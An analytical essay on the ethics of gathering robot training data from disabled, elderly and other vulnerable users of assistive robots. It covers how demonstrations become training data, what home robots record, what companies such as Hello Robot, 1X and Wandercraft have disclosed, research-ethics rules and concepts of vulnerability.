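# Ethical limits on collecting robot training data from vulnerable users of assistive robots

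## How an assistive robot produces training data

Assistive robots help a person with daily tasks, movement, therapy or care that the person cannot easily manage alone. One robot holds out a water bottle so that someone who cannot lift it can drink through a straw. In another home, the same model rolls into the living room and reminds a man with dementia to eat lunch. Makers of humanoid robots promise that their machines will do general housework for owners who may be frail or fit.

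Assistive robots carry cameras and other sensors because they could not work safely without them. Developers also use recordings of what a robot sensed and did, called embodied training data, to teach other robots to act in the physical world, and they have far less of this data than they need. A robot in a disabled person's home can therefore help the person who lives there while also gathering data for general training, which means building models for other people, products or markets.

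The user's circumstances strongly affect whether a provider may ask for both, and what it owes if it does. Some users have no other way to pick up a glass, some are children, and some cannot remember what they agreed to. The answer also depends on facts such as how a recording becomes part of a model, what the recording shows, and what the companies and laboratories have told the public about its use.

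### From a recording to a trained model

Training a robot takes many examples of a task done properly. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) describes the typical example as a recording of a task that someone has completed or attempted. The recording contains images from cameras, often on the robot, and the state of the robot's joints, such as how far the elbow is bent and how wide the gripper is open. It also contains the action that came next, for instance as a new set of joint angles.

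At one instant in a robot arm's reach for a cup, the image shows the cup twenty centimetres ahead and a little to the left, and the joint readings give the arm's posture. A tenth of a second later, the arm has moved slightly forward and left. The image and posture are the input, and that movement is the correct answer. A ten-second reach yields about a hundred such pairs.

The model is a function π with a large number of adjustable parameters, θ. For each moment t it takes the images o_t and the joint state s_t and returns a predicted action, π_θ(o_t, s_t). In a simple version of the method, training means adjusting θ until the average of

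‖π_θ(o_t, s_t) − a_t‖²

over all the recorded moments is as small as possible, where a_t is the action that the human demonstrator actually took. Developers call this behavioral cloning. It belongs to a wider family of methods, imitation learning, in which a model comes to reproduce what an expert did.

That formula doesn't require a name or a face, and the model needs only the cup and the arm. But the images also show whoever was sitting behind the cup, and the entire frame goes into the training set unless somebody crops or blurs it.

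Someone has to supply the correct answers, and one of the most common ways is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, usually watching through its cameras. Potter explains that a major advantage is that the movements are recorded on the machine the developers want to train, so it can perform them. He also lists several drawbacks. Every hour of data requires a robot and a person to operate it. Operators often can't feel what the gripper touches, so their recordings are poor examples of delicate handling. As he understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful. Some companies have nonetheless filled halls with people who steer robots through chores all day.

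Assistive deployment changes the economics of collecting training data, because the robot is already in the home and someone already steers it for other reasons. Hello Robot, a Californian company that makes a wheeled robot called Stretch, reports that people with severe mobility impairments have used a phone app to make it fetch a drink, close the blinds and feed them. If the robot stores the images and commands, each of these tasks also becomes a training demonstration, and the disabled user has done an operator's job without being hired for it. When a company's own operator steers the robot, the demonstration still takes place in someone's home.

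A robot's failures can be more useful for training than its successes. Correction data is the record of a human taking over or correcting the robot when it goes wrong. It is valuable because a model trained by behavioral cloning on only competent demonstrations has no examples of how to recover, since competent people rarely get into trouble. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step and, in the worst case, one error leaves the robot astray for the rest of the task. In a task of T steps, an error at step t then spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about εT²/2. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of a hundred steps, that is roughly five steps, compared with a tenth of a step if the robot could recover at once.

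Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that when a model learns by imitation, its total error can grow with the square of the task's length. A year later, they and Geoffrey Gordon showed that collecting expert answers for the situations the model itself gets into can, under favourable conditions, reduce this growth to roughly linear. Developers therefore want to know what a human did at the moment the robot fumbled.

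A robot failure in a warehouse may involve a dropped box, while one in a home where the robot feeds someone may involve a fork near that person's face. Henry Evans, who is paralyzed and cannot speak, has tested robots at home with his caregivers for about 15 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Hello Robot Sets the Standard for Practical, Safe Home Robots* (2026), he says the emergency stop "gets used surprisingly often." The recordings most useful for training are likely to include some that the person in them would least like strangers to watch.

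### Why developers want real homes

Language models started with far more available training data than robots have. GPT-3, the 2020 model from OpenAI, trained on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of text from the internet, and in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the total stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens. Potter, who cites both figures, finds no equivalent public stock for robots. People wrote that text for their own purposes and left it where others could copy it, but they had no reason to record their joint angles while doing chores. The internet does hold a vast amount of video of people doing chores, but ordinary video shows only the hand, not the motor commands that would make a gripper do the same. Developers have substitutes, such as simulation and staged apartments, though most would still like recordings from places where people live.

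In Silicon Valley Robotics' *Announcing the latest Stretch robot by Hello Robot*, which concerns an earlier model, Hello Robot calls the lack of high-quality robot data a significant barrier for home robots and presents easier data collection in real homes as a selling point. "Labs aren't homes and the differences matter," says Charlie Kemp, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer.

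Some of those differences are physical. Aaron Edsinger, Hello Robot's chief executive, lists cords, thresholds, staircases and children in an interview with Wessling (2026), in *Hello Robot's latest Stretch 4 is bigger, faster, and stronger*. A robot that cannot sense a pet or a child behind it is dangerous, and testing it in a tidy laboratory would not reveal that danger. Other differences concern touch. Better hands do not give a robot experience with many different cupboards. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes a humanoid whose hands have tactile sensing and force control, and judges that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

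Recordings from disabled people's homes clearly add a lot to the training data for robots that feed, dress or fetch for people with impairments, since those tasks hardly occur anywhere else. Kemp told Wessling that Stretch had to grow taller because people in powered wheelchairs hold their heads higher off the ground, the kind of requirement a company learns by observing users. The value of these recordings for general household robots is less obvious. Evans pointed out to IEEE Spectrum that people who use wheelchairs have had their surroundings rebuilt for wheels, and that someone with his level of paralysis can control one or two joints at a time, if lucky. Demonstrations made slowly, in an adapted house, through an interface built for very little movement may be poor training data for a humanoid meant to load dishwashers in unadapted homes. A provider that wants such a user's recordings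 for general training should be able to say what they add that recordings from other people would not.

### What the recordings contain

Stretch 4, which went on sale in May 2026, is a fair example of how these robots are equipped. In its launch announcement, Hello Robot lists two hemispherical lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light and map the surroundings in three dimensions), three high-resolution cameras, a depth camera in the wrist and six laser sensors around the base. The company considered relying on cheap cameras but decided against it because, Edsinger told IEEE Spectrum, richer and more reliable data makes the robot safer and more intelligent. This is a good reason, and it means that removing sensors to protect the user's privacy would also make the robot less safe and less intelligent.

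A robot can sense something without storing a record of it. For example, it can use an image to avoid a door frame and discard it a moment later, and Stretch 4 has a processor that runs AI models on the robot itself. The inventory below therefore covers what a robot in a disabled person's home could record, not how much of it any provider stores.

An assistive robot can record faces and voices. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a robot in a New Hampshire couple's apartment that works out who is in the room using its cameras, onboard sensors and other sensors installed in the home. The robot asks questions aloud and waits for a spoken yes or no. Users who cannot press buttons often depend on speech, so the microphone may be the sensor they most need to keep on.

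The robot can record the floor plan too. Stretch maps a house before it moves around on its own. The map shows where the bed is and which doors are wide enough for a wheelchair, and over a few weeks it also shows which rooms the person has stopped using.

O'Brien reports that Stretch 4 can help a user read the fine print on a prescription bottle, which puts the drug, the dose and usually the patient's name in front of a camera. A log of medication reminders adds the dose times and perhaps the missed doses.

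Help with bodily care exposes the user even more. In Hello Robot's *People Stories / Keith*, a man with quadriplegia describes how the robot identifies pieces of food on a plate, picks one up with a spring-loaded fork and brings it to his face. He hopes it will later brush his teeth and scratch an itch. In New Hampshire, washing prompts start only after the user has entered the bathroom. This spares him needless reminders but requires a sensor to detect that he has gone in. Even with every camera off, a log of when the prompts were triggered would show how often he goes to the bathroom.

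People can be identified by how they move, especially if their movement is atypical. A tremor, a gait or the small head motions someone uses to steer a robot can reveal a diagnosis and how the condition is progressing. Blurring the user's face does not remove this information, and the control log holds it even when no camera points at the user, because slower or shakier hand or neck movements produce slower or shakier commands.

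The robot's data can also include people who never asked for a robot. Keith's account names one of his care partners, a friend and two company staff who have worked with him in his home. Another user's testimonial, on Hello Robot's *Stretch Assist* page, mentions a toddler granddaughter who plays with the robot. Paid carers are in an awkward position because the client's living room is their workplace, so a camera filming the client's meal also films them at work. The number of bystanders tends to rise with the user's dependence, since a household that needs more care generally has more people passing through it.

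### Five deployments and what their operators have disclosed

There is sometimes good evidence that a company trains on footage from its camera-equipped home robots. Often there is only a plausible motive, which is not enough to assume that the company does so.

The evidence is strongest for 1X, a Norwegian-American company whose humanoid, NEO, is meant for households in general, not disabled people in particular. Mielnik (2026) reported in July, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, that operators would steer the robot at first because it could not yet work fully on its own, and that this had raised doubts about privacy. In an October 2025 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, chief executive Bernt Børnich described a "social contract" in which people who buy the robot accept that the company needs their data to improve it.

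That is about as plain a statement of training use as the field offers, and it came from the person in charge, but it is only an interview remark. It does not specify which recordings the company takes, how long it keeps them, or whether an owner who refuses gets the same robot. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the version dated 27 October 2025, does not answer these questions either. It applies to visitors to the company's website and covers contact details, payments, cookies, and advertising partners. It reserves a right to analyze people's use of the website in order to improve services, but it does not cover the robot, including what NEO's cameras capture or what an operator may see.

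It is also unclear whether NEO had reached paying households in any number by early December. In July, Mielnik expected it to appear in American homes at the end of 2026. By late October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра announced in the headline of *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that humanoids had finally reached people's apartments, and the article described NEO as already on sale and controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

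Hello Robot is almost the reverse case, with well-documented home use and very little on training. Keith, the man with quadriplegia, crashed a race car in August 2021 and can now move only his neck and head and, to some extent, his shoulders. He bought a Stretch after long discussions with the company's occupational therapist and its lead for human-robot interaction, who adapted it to voice control. He now tests newer versions and helps the team with other projects. "Being able to eat at my own pace without asking for help" was empowering, he writes. His testimonial is specific and believable evidence of what one person gets from the robot, but it appears on the seller's own website and doesn't show how such users fare on average. It contains nothing about whether recordings of his meals are used for training.

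IEEE Spectrum reports that Hello Robot, unlike most of its competitors, does not plan to use its hardware to gather huge amounts of data in the hope that autonomy will follow. Kemp would rather sell the platform that developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks) choose to build on. But Edsinger wants to work with those developers on dexterous manipulation inside homes, and such a partnership would need data from somewhere. The company's strategy also does not bind its customers. It counts more than a thousand users in 23 countries, and researchers have already taken earlier Stretch robots into real homes to collect data.

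In Hello Robot's home pilots, engineers and an occupational therapist bring Stretch 4 to a small number of people by invitation and work with them to "develop and refine Stretch's capabilities," according to the company's page. Kemp told Wessling that the pilots should prepare the way for a later version, which would be the actual assistive product. Participants are therefore helping to design something for other people, but the company has not publicly said that their recordings also become training examples.

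Hello Robot's *Terms of Sale* describe Stretch 4 as an evaluation kit for professionals and require the buyer to confirm that the purchase is solely for evaluation, research and development "in a non-residential environment." Yet the company designed the robot for pilots in the homes of severely disabled people, and one already works in a New Hampshire apartment. The clause comes from American radio-equipment rules meant to limit electrical interference, and it applies because the Federal Communications Commission has not yet authorized the robot. An ordinary disabled customer therefore cannot yet buy Stretch 4 for home use (Keith bought an earlier model), so anyone who has it at home has it through a company, a laboratory or a similar intermediary.

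In the contract's short article on privacy, Hello Robot promises not to sell "your information" and to share it only where the law compels it, where a service such as shipping or support requires it, or where the customer agrees. The customer is whoever placed the order, so when a laboratory buys the robot, the promise is made to the laboratory and not to the person the robot records. The article does not mention the robot's recordings, and it refers readers to a separate privacy policy for details of how the company handles personal information.

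The New Hampshire apartment belongs to Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59. Brian has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012 and also has dementia. Brenda uses a motorized wheelchair and looks after him. After their second service dog died, she wrote to Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, to ask about robotic dogs, and the couple got a Stretch 4 they call Robbie. O'Brien describes a written care protocol on their wall, with exercise instructions, reminders for meals and medicine, an evening routine, and the washing prompts. Robbie seems to help them both. Brian says the prompts "just really kind of set me free almost," and Brenda can now leave him with Robbie while she buys groceries. She used to have them delivered because she was afraid to be away too long.

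The university laboratory runs the pilot with money from the National Institute on Aging, a US government agency. Nothing in O'Brien's report suggests that the laboratory uses the data to train models for anyone else, and a project that delivers scripted reminders has no obvious need to train any. Researchers may study the recordings without training anything on them. Federally funded research on people normally requires ethics board review and a consent document, which would show much better than a newspaper feature what the couple agreed to and who, if anyone, agreed on Brian's behalf.

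In 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and Ministry of Civil Affairs announced a much larger program, a pilot running from 2025 to 2027 in which manufacturers test elder-care robots with older people in homes, communities and care institutions. Such trials are bound to produce recordings, and manufacturers need some of them to find faults. But a call for trials does not settle who keeps the data or whether a firm may train a general model on it. The answers may differ among the many firms and types of robot involved, and the program's size alone is not grounds for describing all of it as a data-gathering exercise.

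Enactic, a Japanese start-up, works with care facilities. The one difference from the cases above is that the institution is the customer, and residents meet the robot because they live there. Enactic is also behind OpenArm, an open-source robot arm for research on robot learning that supports teleoperation and the collection of demonstrations. The company therefore has the technical means to turn work in a care home into training data and an evident interest in doing so, but this does not show that it does. Classifying the deployment would require knowing what data the robots store on the ward, whether the data leave the building, and what the residents, their families and the night staff have heard about it.

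## What makes a deployment dual-purpose

The same camera in a care home can make a recording that the provider deletes within seconds or one that it uses to train a factory robot. A definition of dual-purpose deployment therefore has to start from how the provider uses recordings.

### One dropped cup, four purposes

Suppose a robot tries to hand a cup of water to a woman with a tremor. It opens its gripper as soon as it senses her fingers on the cup, but she has not closed her hand yet, and the cup falls. Her husband takes over the controls, steers the arm back and uses it to hold a second cup in place until she has it. The robot has now recorded perhaps twenty seconds of video, joint positions, gripper forces and the husband's commands.

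The robot needs some of this data immediately to operate. It has to detect that the cup is gone and stop moving its arm toward her. It can discard the images a moment later.

If the robot keeps the clip, it can adapt to this particular user. It might learn that she takes about two seconds to close her hand, and let go later next time. This requires storing the data for days or weeks, but the data can stay on the robot.

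The manufacturer may also want the clip to improve the product for similar users. Its engineers compare the clip with forty others from people with tremors, discover that they set the release timing using their own steady hands, and send a correction to the woman and others with the same problem. By then, the clip has left the house and somebody has probably watched it.

Finally, the company can add the clip to a general training dataset and build a model for hotel kitchens or warehouses, even if she never benefits from it. The husband's rescue makes the clip attractive for this because examples of recovery are scarce.

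The boundary between the last two purposes is blurred because a correction for similar users also serves other people. It helps to ask whether the person in the recording receives the result and whether it meets a need she has. Better timing for shaky hands meets both conditions, while a warehouse gripper meets neither. A general household model that the maker also installs on her robot is harder to classify. Providers will be tempted to call this product improvement, but the label is fair only to the extent that recordings like hers improved her own robot.

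The provider has more to justify at each step because each use of the clip has less to do with why the woman has a robot. She cannot have the cup without the first use. She could refuse the second and put up with spills. The third is a favor to people in her position that also benefits her, but the fourth is a favor to a company and its other customers. Later uses are also harder to undo. The robot can erase its own settings for her, but training a model on the clip and millions of other examples changes the model's parameters, and deleting the file does not change them back.

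The uses do not become more intrusive in the same order. An engineer fixing the release timing may watch her face and hear her swear, while general training could, in principle, use only joint angles and gripper forces. A provider therefore has to assess the harm to her privacy separately from the question of whose benefit justifies the use.

A deployment is dual-purpose when the provider places a robot with someone both to help that person and to collect data for general training. One test is whether the provider would record less, delete data sooner or remove the robot if it gave up the training purpose. If so, that purpose affects what happens in the home. If not, the provider may still have intended both uses from the start, which can only be determined from its plans at the time. A provider that first considers training after the recordings already exist is making secondary use of care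 data, which is subject to separate legal tests. Anything it records after deciding to use the data for training serves both purposes.

### Research, quality improvement, paid work and telemetry

Several familiar activities resemble dual-purpose deployment, and a provider may prefer one of their names.

In clinical research, investigators write down a question and a procedure beforehand and stop when they have an answer. They might compare two groups of patients to find out whether a robot reduces spills. Collecting data for general training has no such question and no natural end, because another recording nearly always improves the model a little. A deployment can serve both purposes if a company sponsors a trial and keeps the recordings to train its models. The ethics board's approval of the trial then covers that training only if the company told the board about it.

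A hospital that reviews its own dropped cups to drop fewer is doing quality improvement, and the benefit stays on the ward. Manufacturers do something similar on a larger scale. In 2025 Wandercraft, a French maker of exoskeletons (motorized frames worn to walk), asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to widen the approved uses of its hospital model. According to the clearance record reproduced in Innolitics' *Atalante X (K250904)*, the company submitted data from the routine sessions of 978 patients, including 212 with strokes, 136 with spinal cord injuries and 99 with multiple sclerosis. The FDA then cleared the device for people with multiple sclerosis and for injuries higher up the spine. This is the third purpose at its best, since patients' data made the device available to others with similar impairments.

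Paid data work can produce the same clip. At a technology fair in Fuzhou, a worker in a virtual-reality headset taught a robot to pick up a paper cup (China Daily, 2026). The company, Joyful Embodied, plans a large facility for such recordings. A worker like this supplies training data as a job, on someone else's premises, and can quit without losing help with drinking.

Ordinary product telemetry consists of data such as error codes and hours of use, the kind a dishwasher sends its maker. A log entry that a grasp failed at 14:02 is telemetry, but with the video attached it becomes a training example. This distinction is hard to draw for body-worn robots. Joint angles and foot pressures look like technical readings about a machine, but they are also a record of the wearer's body, and walking robots learn from them.

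### Where US ethics review stops

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, covers systematic investigations "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." The research must also involve a human subject, roughly a living person with whom the investigators interact or whose identifiable private information they use. An ethics board, called an institutional review board, must then approve the work, or the institution must find it exempt. But the rule applies only where a federal agency funds or conducts the research, or where an institution has chosen to follow it more widely. Separate FDA rules require board review for clinical tests of medical devices, whoever funds them.

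A company that trains a model on recordings of the dropped cup can stay outside these rules without hiding anything. Its work is systematic, but it can describe the aim as building a better gripper. It can remove names and faces and argue that the remaining data identifies nobody. It has no federal grant. It is also not testing a medical device, either because the robot isn't one or because the recordings come from everyday use of a device already on the market.

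The argument about aim is the weakest of these, because a company builds a general model so that what happened in one kitchen will apply in others. People usually call this product development because the company keeps the result as a file, while researchers publish what they find. But whether the result is published is a poor guide to what the woman risks. A university team with a federal grant would have to go to its review board if it watched the same forty clips to write a paper on tremor, even though publication makes the work easier for outsiders to check.

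The most direct treatment of the problem for robots is *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan, 2016), which notes that even collaborations between companies and academics often do not trigger review. Some firms have private ethics boards, but nobody standardizes them. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a 60-year-old woman with early Alzheimer's disease uses a memory robot in a study supervised by her doctor. When the study ends, she buys the robot and takes it home. Her illness and the robot's sensors are unchanged, but federal health privacy law no longer protects the data, and the company sells it to brokers. An insurer then uses it to refuse her a new life insurance policy.

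Companies can also experiment on users without calling it an experiment. In A/B testing, a firm gives two groups different versions of a product and compares the results. The stakes are small for a shopping site, but if a robot prompts people to take their medicine, one group may get worse prompts. Sedenberg and colleagues list less effective therapy among the risks that research may impose.

They propose that makers of therapeutic robots follow both privacy principles and research ethics, whether or not the law requires it. The privacy principles come from the Fair Information Practices, which date from 1973. People should be able to learn that a data system exists, see and correct their own records, and prevent new uses they have not agreed to, and whoever holds the data must guard against misuse. The research ethics come from the Belmont Report, the 1970s document on which American research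 rules are based. Its principles are respect for persons (chiefly through informed consent), beneficence (a favorable balance of benefit over harm) and justice in who bears the burdens of research.

The privacy principles and research ethics each cover something the other does not. The privacy principles would let the woman with the tremor find out about the clip, look at it and block its use in a warehouse model, but they would offer little further guidance if she agreed to that use. Under research ethics, beneficence would still require the provider to show that the clip is worth the exposure, and justice would require a reason for getting it from her and not from the worker in Fuzhou. But research ethics developed around studies that end, and it gives less guidance on a machine that may record for years. The privacy principles suit that situation better because they include continuing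 rights of access and correction.

Under some of the recommendations, users could allow all research or only certain kinds, and change their minds later. Outside researchers could send their code to an encrypted store and receive results without holding the recordings. If a study has to begin before people can consent, the researchers should use the data only after those people agree, and destroy it if they refuse.

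This remedy for the review gap is limited because a firm may decline, and Sedenberg and colleagues expect economic incentives to be a large barrier. Their paper also aims to make robots "research ready" and mostly assumes that the research will improve therapy, so it barely covers models for other industries. Under its reading of Belmont, however, research that advances the interests of the people studied is preferable to research that serves the general population. General training on disabled users' recordings is harder to justify by this standard, and a provider would need to show why it cannot get equivalent data elsewhere.

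### The assistive pretext and the affordability reply

Long before robots, disabled people contributed knowledge to technologies that also served others. *Deaf Jam* (2010), by Mara Mills, a historian of communication technology at New York University, examines the sound spectrograph, a 1940s device that turns speech into a visible pattern. Telephone engineers built it both to support deaf people's communication and to make telephone transmission more efficient. Deaf people who learned to read the patterns provided the best evidence of which features of speech carry information, and the device later influenced information theory. Mills argues that deafness served the engineers as an "assistive pretext," since they quickly turned to more profitable applications.

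In an interview with Mulvin in *Talking it Out*, she defines the term more closely. Disability is both "a precursor and pretense": it justifies research funding, or provides a test market, for a technology that its makers ultimately direct elsewhere. She distinguishes this from cross-purpose collaboration, in which a disability group and a firm work together toward different and often conflicting ends, and from technology removal, in which a firm takes over disabled people's devices or techniques and shuts them out of the result. The distinction matters because only the pretext involves a pretense, whereas each side in a cross-purpose collaboration may know what the other wants.

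The New Republic's *How Disabled People Get Exploited to Build the Technology of War* describes a robotic example. In 2006 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program to give wounded soldiers better artificial arms. One result, the LUKE arm, cost $250,000 and had few users. Researchers realized they could mount the technology on mobile robots, and according to the magazine, it was put to use in small military machines that handle unexploded bombs. The article is a polemic, and bomb disposal does prevent people from losing limbs, but the example shows how a program can keep its humane justification after its main users have changed.

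The reply to Mills is that assistive devices are expensive because their development costs are spread over few sales, and a wider market brings the price down. Wandercraft's hospital exoskeleton is in more than 150 centers, while a single industrial customer, the carmaker Renault, plans to run 350 of the company's humanoids by the end of 2027. When Renault Group (2025) announced its minority stake in Wandercraft, it promised to cut the cost of both exoskeletons and robots by applying its mass-production methods, and to help bring Eve, a personal exoskeleton, to market. Medical Design & Development's *Wandercraft Raises $75M to Bring Self-Balancing Exoskeleton to Market* reports that the $75 million in equity and debt the company raised that year was for Eve and the hospital device as well as the humanoid.

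This reply is persuasive for motors, factories and investment, though users may not see lower prices, since a promise to cut costs doesn't commit anyone to passing on the savings. It is a very weak defense of using patients' recordings, because spreading the cost of a motor over more machines requires no one's data. A company that relies on it to justify general training must also argue that the recordings themselves open the wider market.

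### What Wandercraft and Fourier carried over

Wandercraft's work for disabled people looks too long and substantial to be a mere pretext. According to the company's own *A Dream Turned into a Mission*, it began in Paris in 2012, when Nicolas Simon saw a walking robot at his engineering school and thought of his brother, who was losing the ability to walk. Its first exoskeleton received European approval in 2019. The company was still developing Eve when it took up humanoids, and in 2026 the FDA approved Eve for home use by people with spinal cord injuries.

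Wandercraft's humanoid, Calvin-40, is nevertheless built for heavy industrial work. In September the company announced twelve customers for it, including some of the world's largest car, logistics and defense organizations (Wandercraft, 2026). A patient who was glad to help other patients walk might object to helping a defense contractor, even if Wandercraft was founded with sincere intentions.

The hardware and control methods clearly moved from the exoskeleton to the humanoid. Wandercraft describes all its robots as using the same self-balancing technology, and it built the first Calvin prototype in 40 days. Since balancing depends on software as much as on motors, some of the software must have moved too. In NVIDIA's *Wandercraft Begins Clinical Trials for Physical AI-Powered Personal Exoskeleton*, Simon says that the company also applies technology from humanoid robotics to the exoskeleton,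 so its disabled users benefit from the wider field as well.

The description of Wandercraft attached to Renault Group's 2025 announcement is unusually direct about the use of patient data. According to the description, the company's exoskeletons together take more than a million steps a month, which feed a neural network trained on real-world movement, and the dataset "powers" the next generation of exoskeletons and robots, "starting with Calvin 40." About a hundred of the exoskeletons were then in use in hospitals, so people in rehabilitation presumably took most of those steps. At one step per second, a million steps is roughly 280 hours of walking. That isn't a vast amount of data, but it shows a two-legged machine balancing under a load that shifts and stiffens, which may be useful for a robot that has to carry tires.

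The statement is promotional copy, and "powers" could mean almost anything from training Calvin's controller to checking a simulation. The data can't account for the whole robot, because the hospital exoskeleton has powered joints only at the hips, knees and ankles, and its data could not have trained Calvin to grasp. Renault Group's *Calvin a new generation robot is born* describes development in Wandercraft's Paris laboratories, then in a replica of a wheel workshop and then at the factory, and does not mention patients. By September 2026 Wandercraft was attributing Calvin's further progress to data from Calvin's own deployments, and it described the contribution of medical robotics as "experience."

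It is also unclear what the patients were told. Wandercraft's privacy policy of 31 July 2026 covers its websites, its apps and data that the exoskeleton transmits. It lists improving products and support among its purposes, on the legal ground of the company's legitimate interests, which does not require consent. Wandercraft also reserves the right to use de-identified data for lawful business purposes without further notice. The policy does not list training humanoids as a purpose, though the company could probably argue that one of these provisions covers it. The policy is also dated a year after the claim about the million steps, and it does not show what hospital patients agreed to before then.

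Renault dates its interest in Calvin to a conference on 1 October 2024, where a Wandercraft co-founder announced that the company intended to produce humanoids. If that intention was new, training on steps recorded before then was secondary use. Hospitals that kept using the exoskeletons while the company used their patients' steps in its humanoid program were hosting a dual-purpose deployment, probably without thinking of it as one. Wandercraft may still owe those patients an explanation, even if it never used the exoskeletons as a pretext for collecting training data.

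The suspicion of pretext is stronger for Fourier, a company in Shanghai, but the evidence about data is weaker. Chris's *Meet Alex Gu, Founder of Fourier, company behind the GR-3 Care-bot* reproduces translated interviews from 2023 in which the founder, Gu Jie, says he had been thinking about a humanoid for nearly 20 years. His team debated building one in 2016, a year after the company's founding, and decided it was too early. Fourier released its first leg exoskeleton in 2017, started a confidential humanoid project in 2019 and was spending 70 percent of its resources on humanoids by 2023. Looking back, Gu says the company's work had been heading toward a humanoid all along.

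Even so, rehabilitation was more than a cover story, and Mills's phrase fits the founder's ambition better than it fits what happened to the patients. Gu describes long visits to hospital wards where hundreds of patients did monotonous exercises by hand, and the company sold the products it built for them. In May 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intelligent robots aid elderly rehabilitation in Shanghai* reported that Fourier's rehabilitation system was in more than 300 clinical departments, one of which had treated over 4,600 patients since 2022. The humanoids have partly returned to care. WIPO's *Fourier*, a profile by the UN's intellectual property agency, describes the GR-3 of August 2025 as a "Care-bot" for companionship and assistance.

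Most of what Gu says carried over to the humanoids is hardware. Fourier began designing its own actuators, units that combine motor, gearing and electronics, for its second exoskeleton in 2018, and later developed more types for humanoids. Gu also credits sensors, suppliers and the work on self-balancing, which involves control software. For training, he says, the company recorded people's whole-body movements with sensors and built a library of gaits. He does not identify those people, but patients relearning to walk seem unlikely models for a robot meant to walk at ten kilometers an hour. Fourier has also used simulation, according to NVIDIA.

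None of these sources mentions or rules out training a humanoid on patients' data. The Shanghai government describes the rehabilitation robots as "data-connected" without specifying where the data goes. The company has operated under two names, Fourier and Fourier Rehab, since 2024 (The Robot Report, *Fourier Intelligence rebrands to Fourier and Fourier Rehab*, 2024). A hospital that buys the system could ask in writing whether anything recorded in a therapy session passes between Fourier and Fourier Rehab.

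## What vulnerability means and what it requires

A patient relearning to walk in a hospital exoskeleton is in a poor position to ask where the data from each step goes. Research ethicists call such people vulnerable, meaning they are more likely than others to be harmed or treated unfairly if they take part in a study. Ethics codes have long required extra protection for vulnerable people, but they differ on how to identify them and on whether protecting them means excluding them from research.

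### Listed groups and layers of circumstance

The older approach lists vulnerable groups. The Belmont Report of 1979, which the US health department reprints as *Read the Belmont Report*, gives racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and the institutionalized as examples. It does so because of how research had treated such groups. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, poor ward patients bore most of the burdens of research while private patients got most of the improved care. In the Tuskegee study, researchers kept effective treatment from poor Black men to keep observing untreated syphilis. The report therefore sets an order of preference, with adults before children. If research carries risks and offers no therapy, investigators should turn to less burdened groups before people in institutions, unless they are studying the institutionalized group's own condition.

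A list of vulnerable groups is easy to apply, but it can change even when the people on it have not. The Common Rule used to count "handicapped" people and pregnant women as vulnerable. A revision removed both groups, and PRIM&R (2017), an American association of research ethics professionals, welcomed the change. The revised list has children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and economically or educationally disadvantaged people. The rule now also treats vulnerability purely as a matter of coercion and undue influence. PRIM&R objects that researchers can wrong people in other ways, such as singling them out for burdens or excluding them because including them is inconvenient.

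The philosopher Florencia Luna thinks of vulnerability as layers that a person can acquire or lose as circumstances change, and rejects the idea that it is a label fixed to a group. *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (Luna, 2019) turns this metaphor into a procedure, which *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* (Palk, Bitta and colleagues, 2020) explains for ethics boards. A board first identifies the layers, then asks what would trigger each one. A psychiatric diagnosis, for example, exposes a patient to stigma only where other people hold it against her. The board also looks for cascade layers, which create or worsen others. A student with an undiagnosed disorder may fail her courses and leave university, which aggravates her symptoms and then causes her to lose friends. The board deals first with the layers most likely to do serious harm, and usually gives cascade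 layers the highest priority.

On this account, excluding people from research can add to their vulnerability. Palk and colleagues discuss psychiatric inpatients, whom review boards sometimes exclude from genetic studies that admit outpatients. Many people with schizophrenia score as well as people without it on tests of decision-making capacity. A board that excludes all inpatients denies them the chance to take a capacity test it has approved, along with any benefit the research might have offered.

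*The concept of ‘vulnerability’ in research ethics* argues that vulnerability is a useful concept if it alerts reviewers to problems they would otherwise miss. This is a modest defense against critics who say the concept adds nothing to those of harm and consent. It is enough here because a provider that checks only for a signature will miss many such problems.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the best-known international code for medical research, is now close to Luna's position. It attributes vulnerability to factors that "may be fixed or contextual and dynamic" and requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against those of inclusion. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, many people consulted on the revision complained that excluding vulnerable people by default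 had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge."

The Declaration still sets strict conditions for research with people in situations of particular vulnerability. The research must respond to their health needs and priorities, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if a less vulnerable group could not take their place, or if leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen disparities. As in the older lists, anyone unable to give consent automatically counts as particularly vulnerable. Most of a robot company's product development is not medical research, so the Declaration does not bind it, but the conditions are a sensible standard for judging what the company does.

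### Five reasons a user may be unable to refuse

Limited capacity, dependence on the provider, deference to carers, poverty and isolation can each lead someone to accept recording they would otherwise refuse, and these problems need different remedies.

A person with limited capacity may not understand or remember what the recordings are for. A shorter explanation, repeated on another day, sometimes solves this. If it doesn't, a proxy has to take part in the decision. A person who depends on the provider may understand everything but still agree because refusing could mean losing the robot. A better explanation doesn't remove that pressure, so the robot has to work just as well after she refuses.

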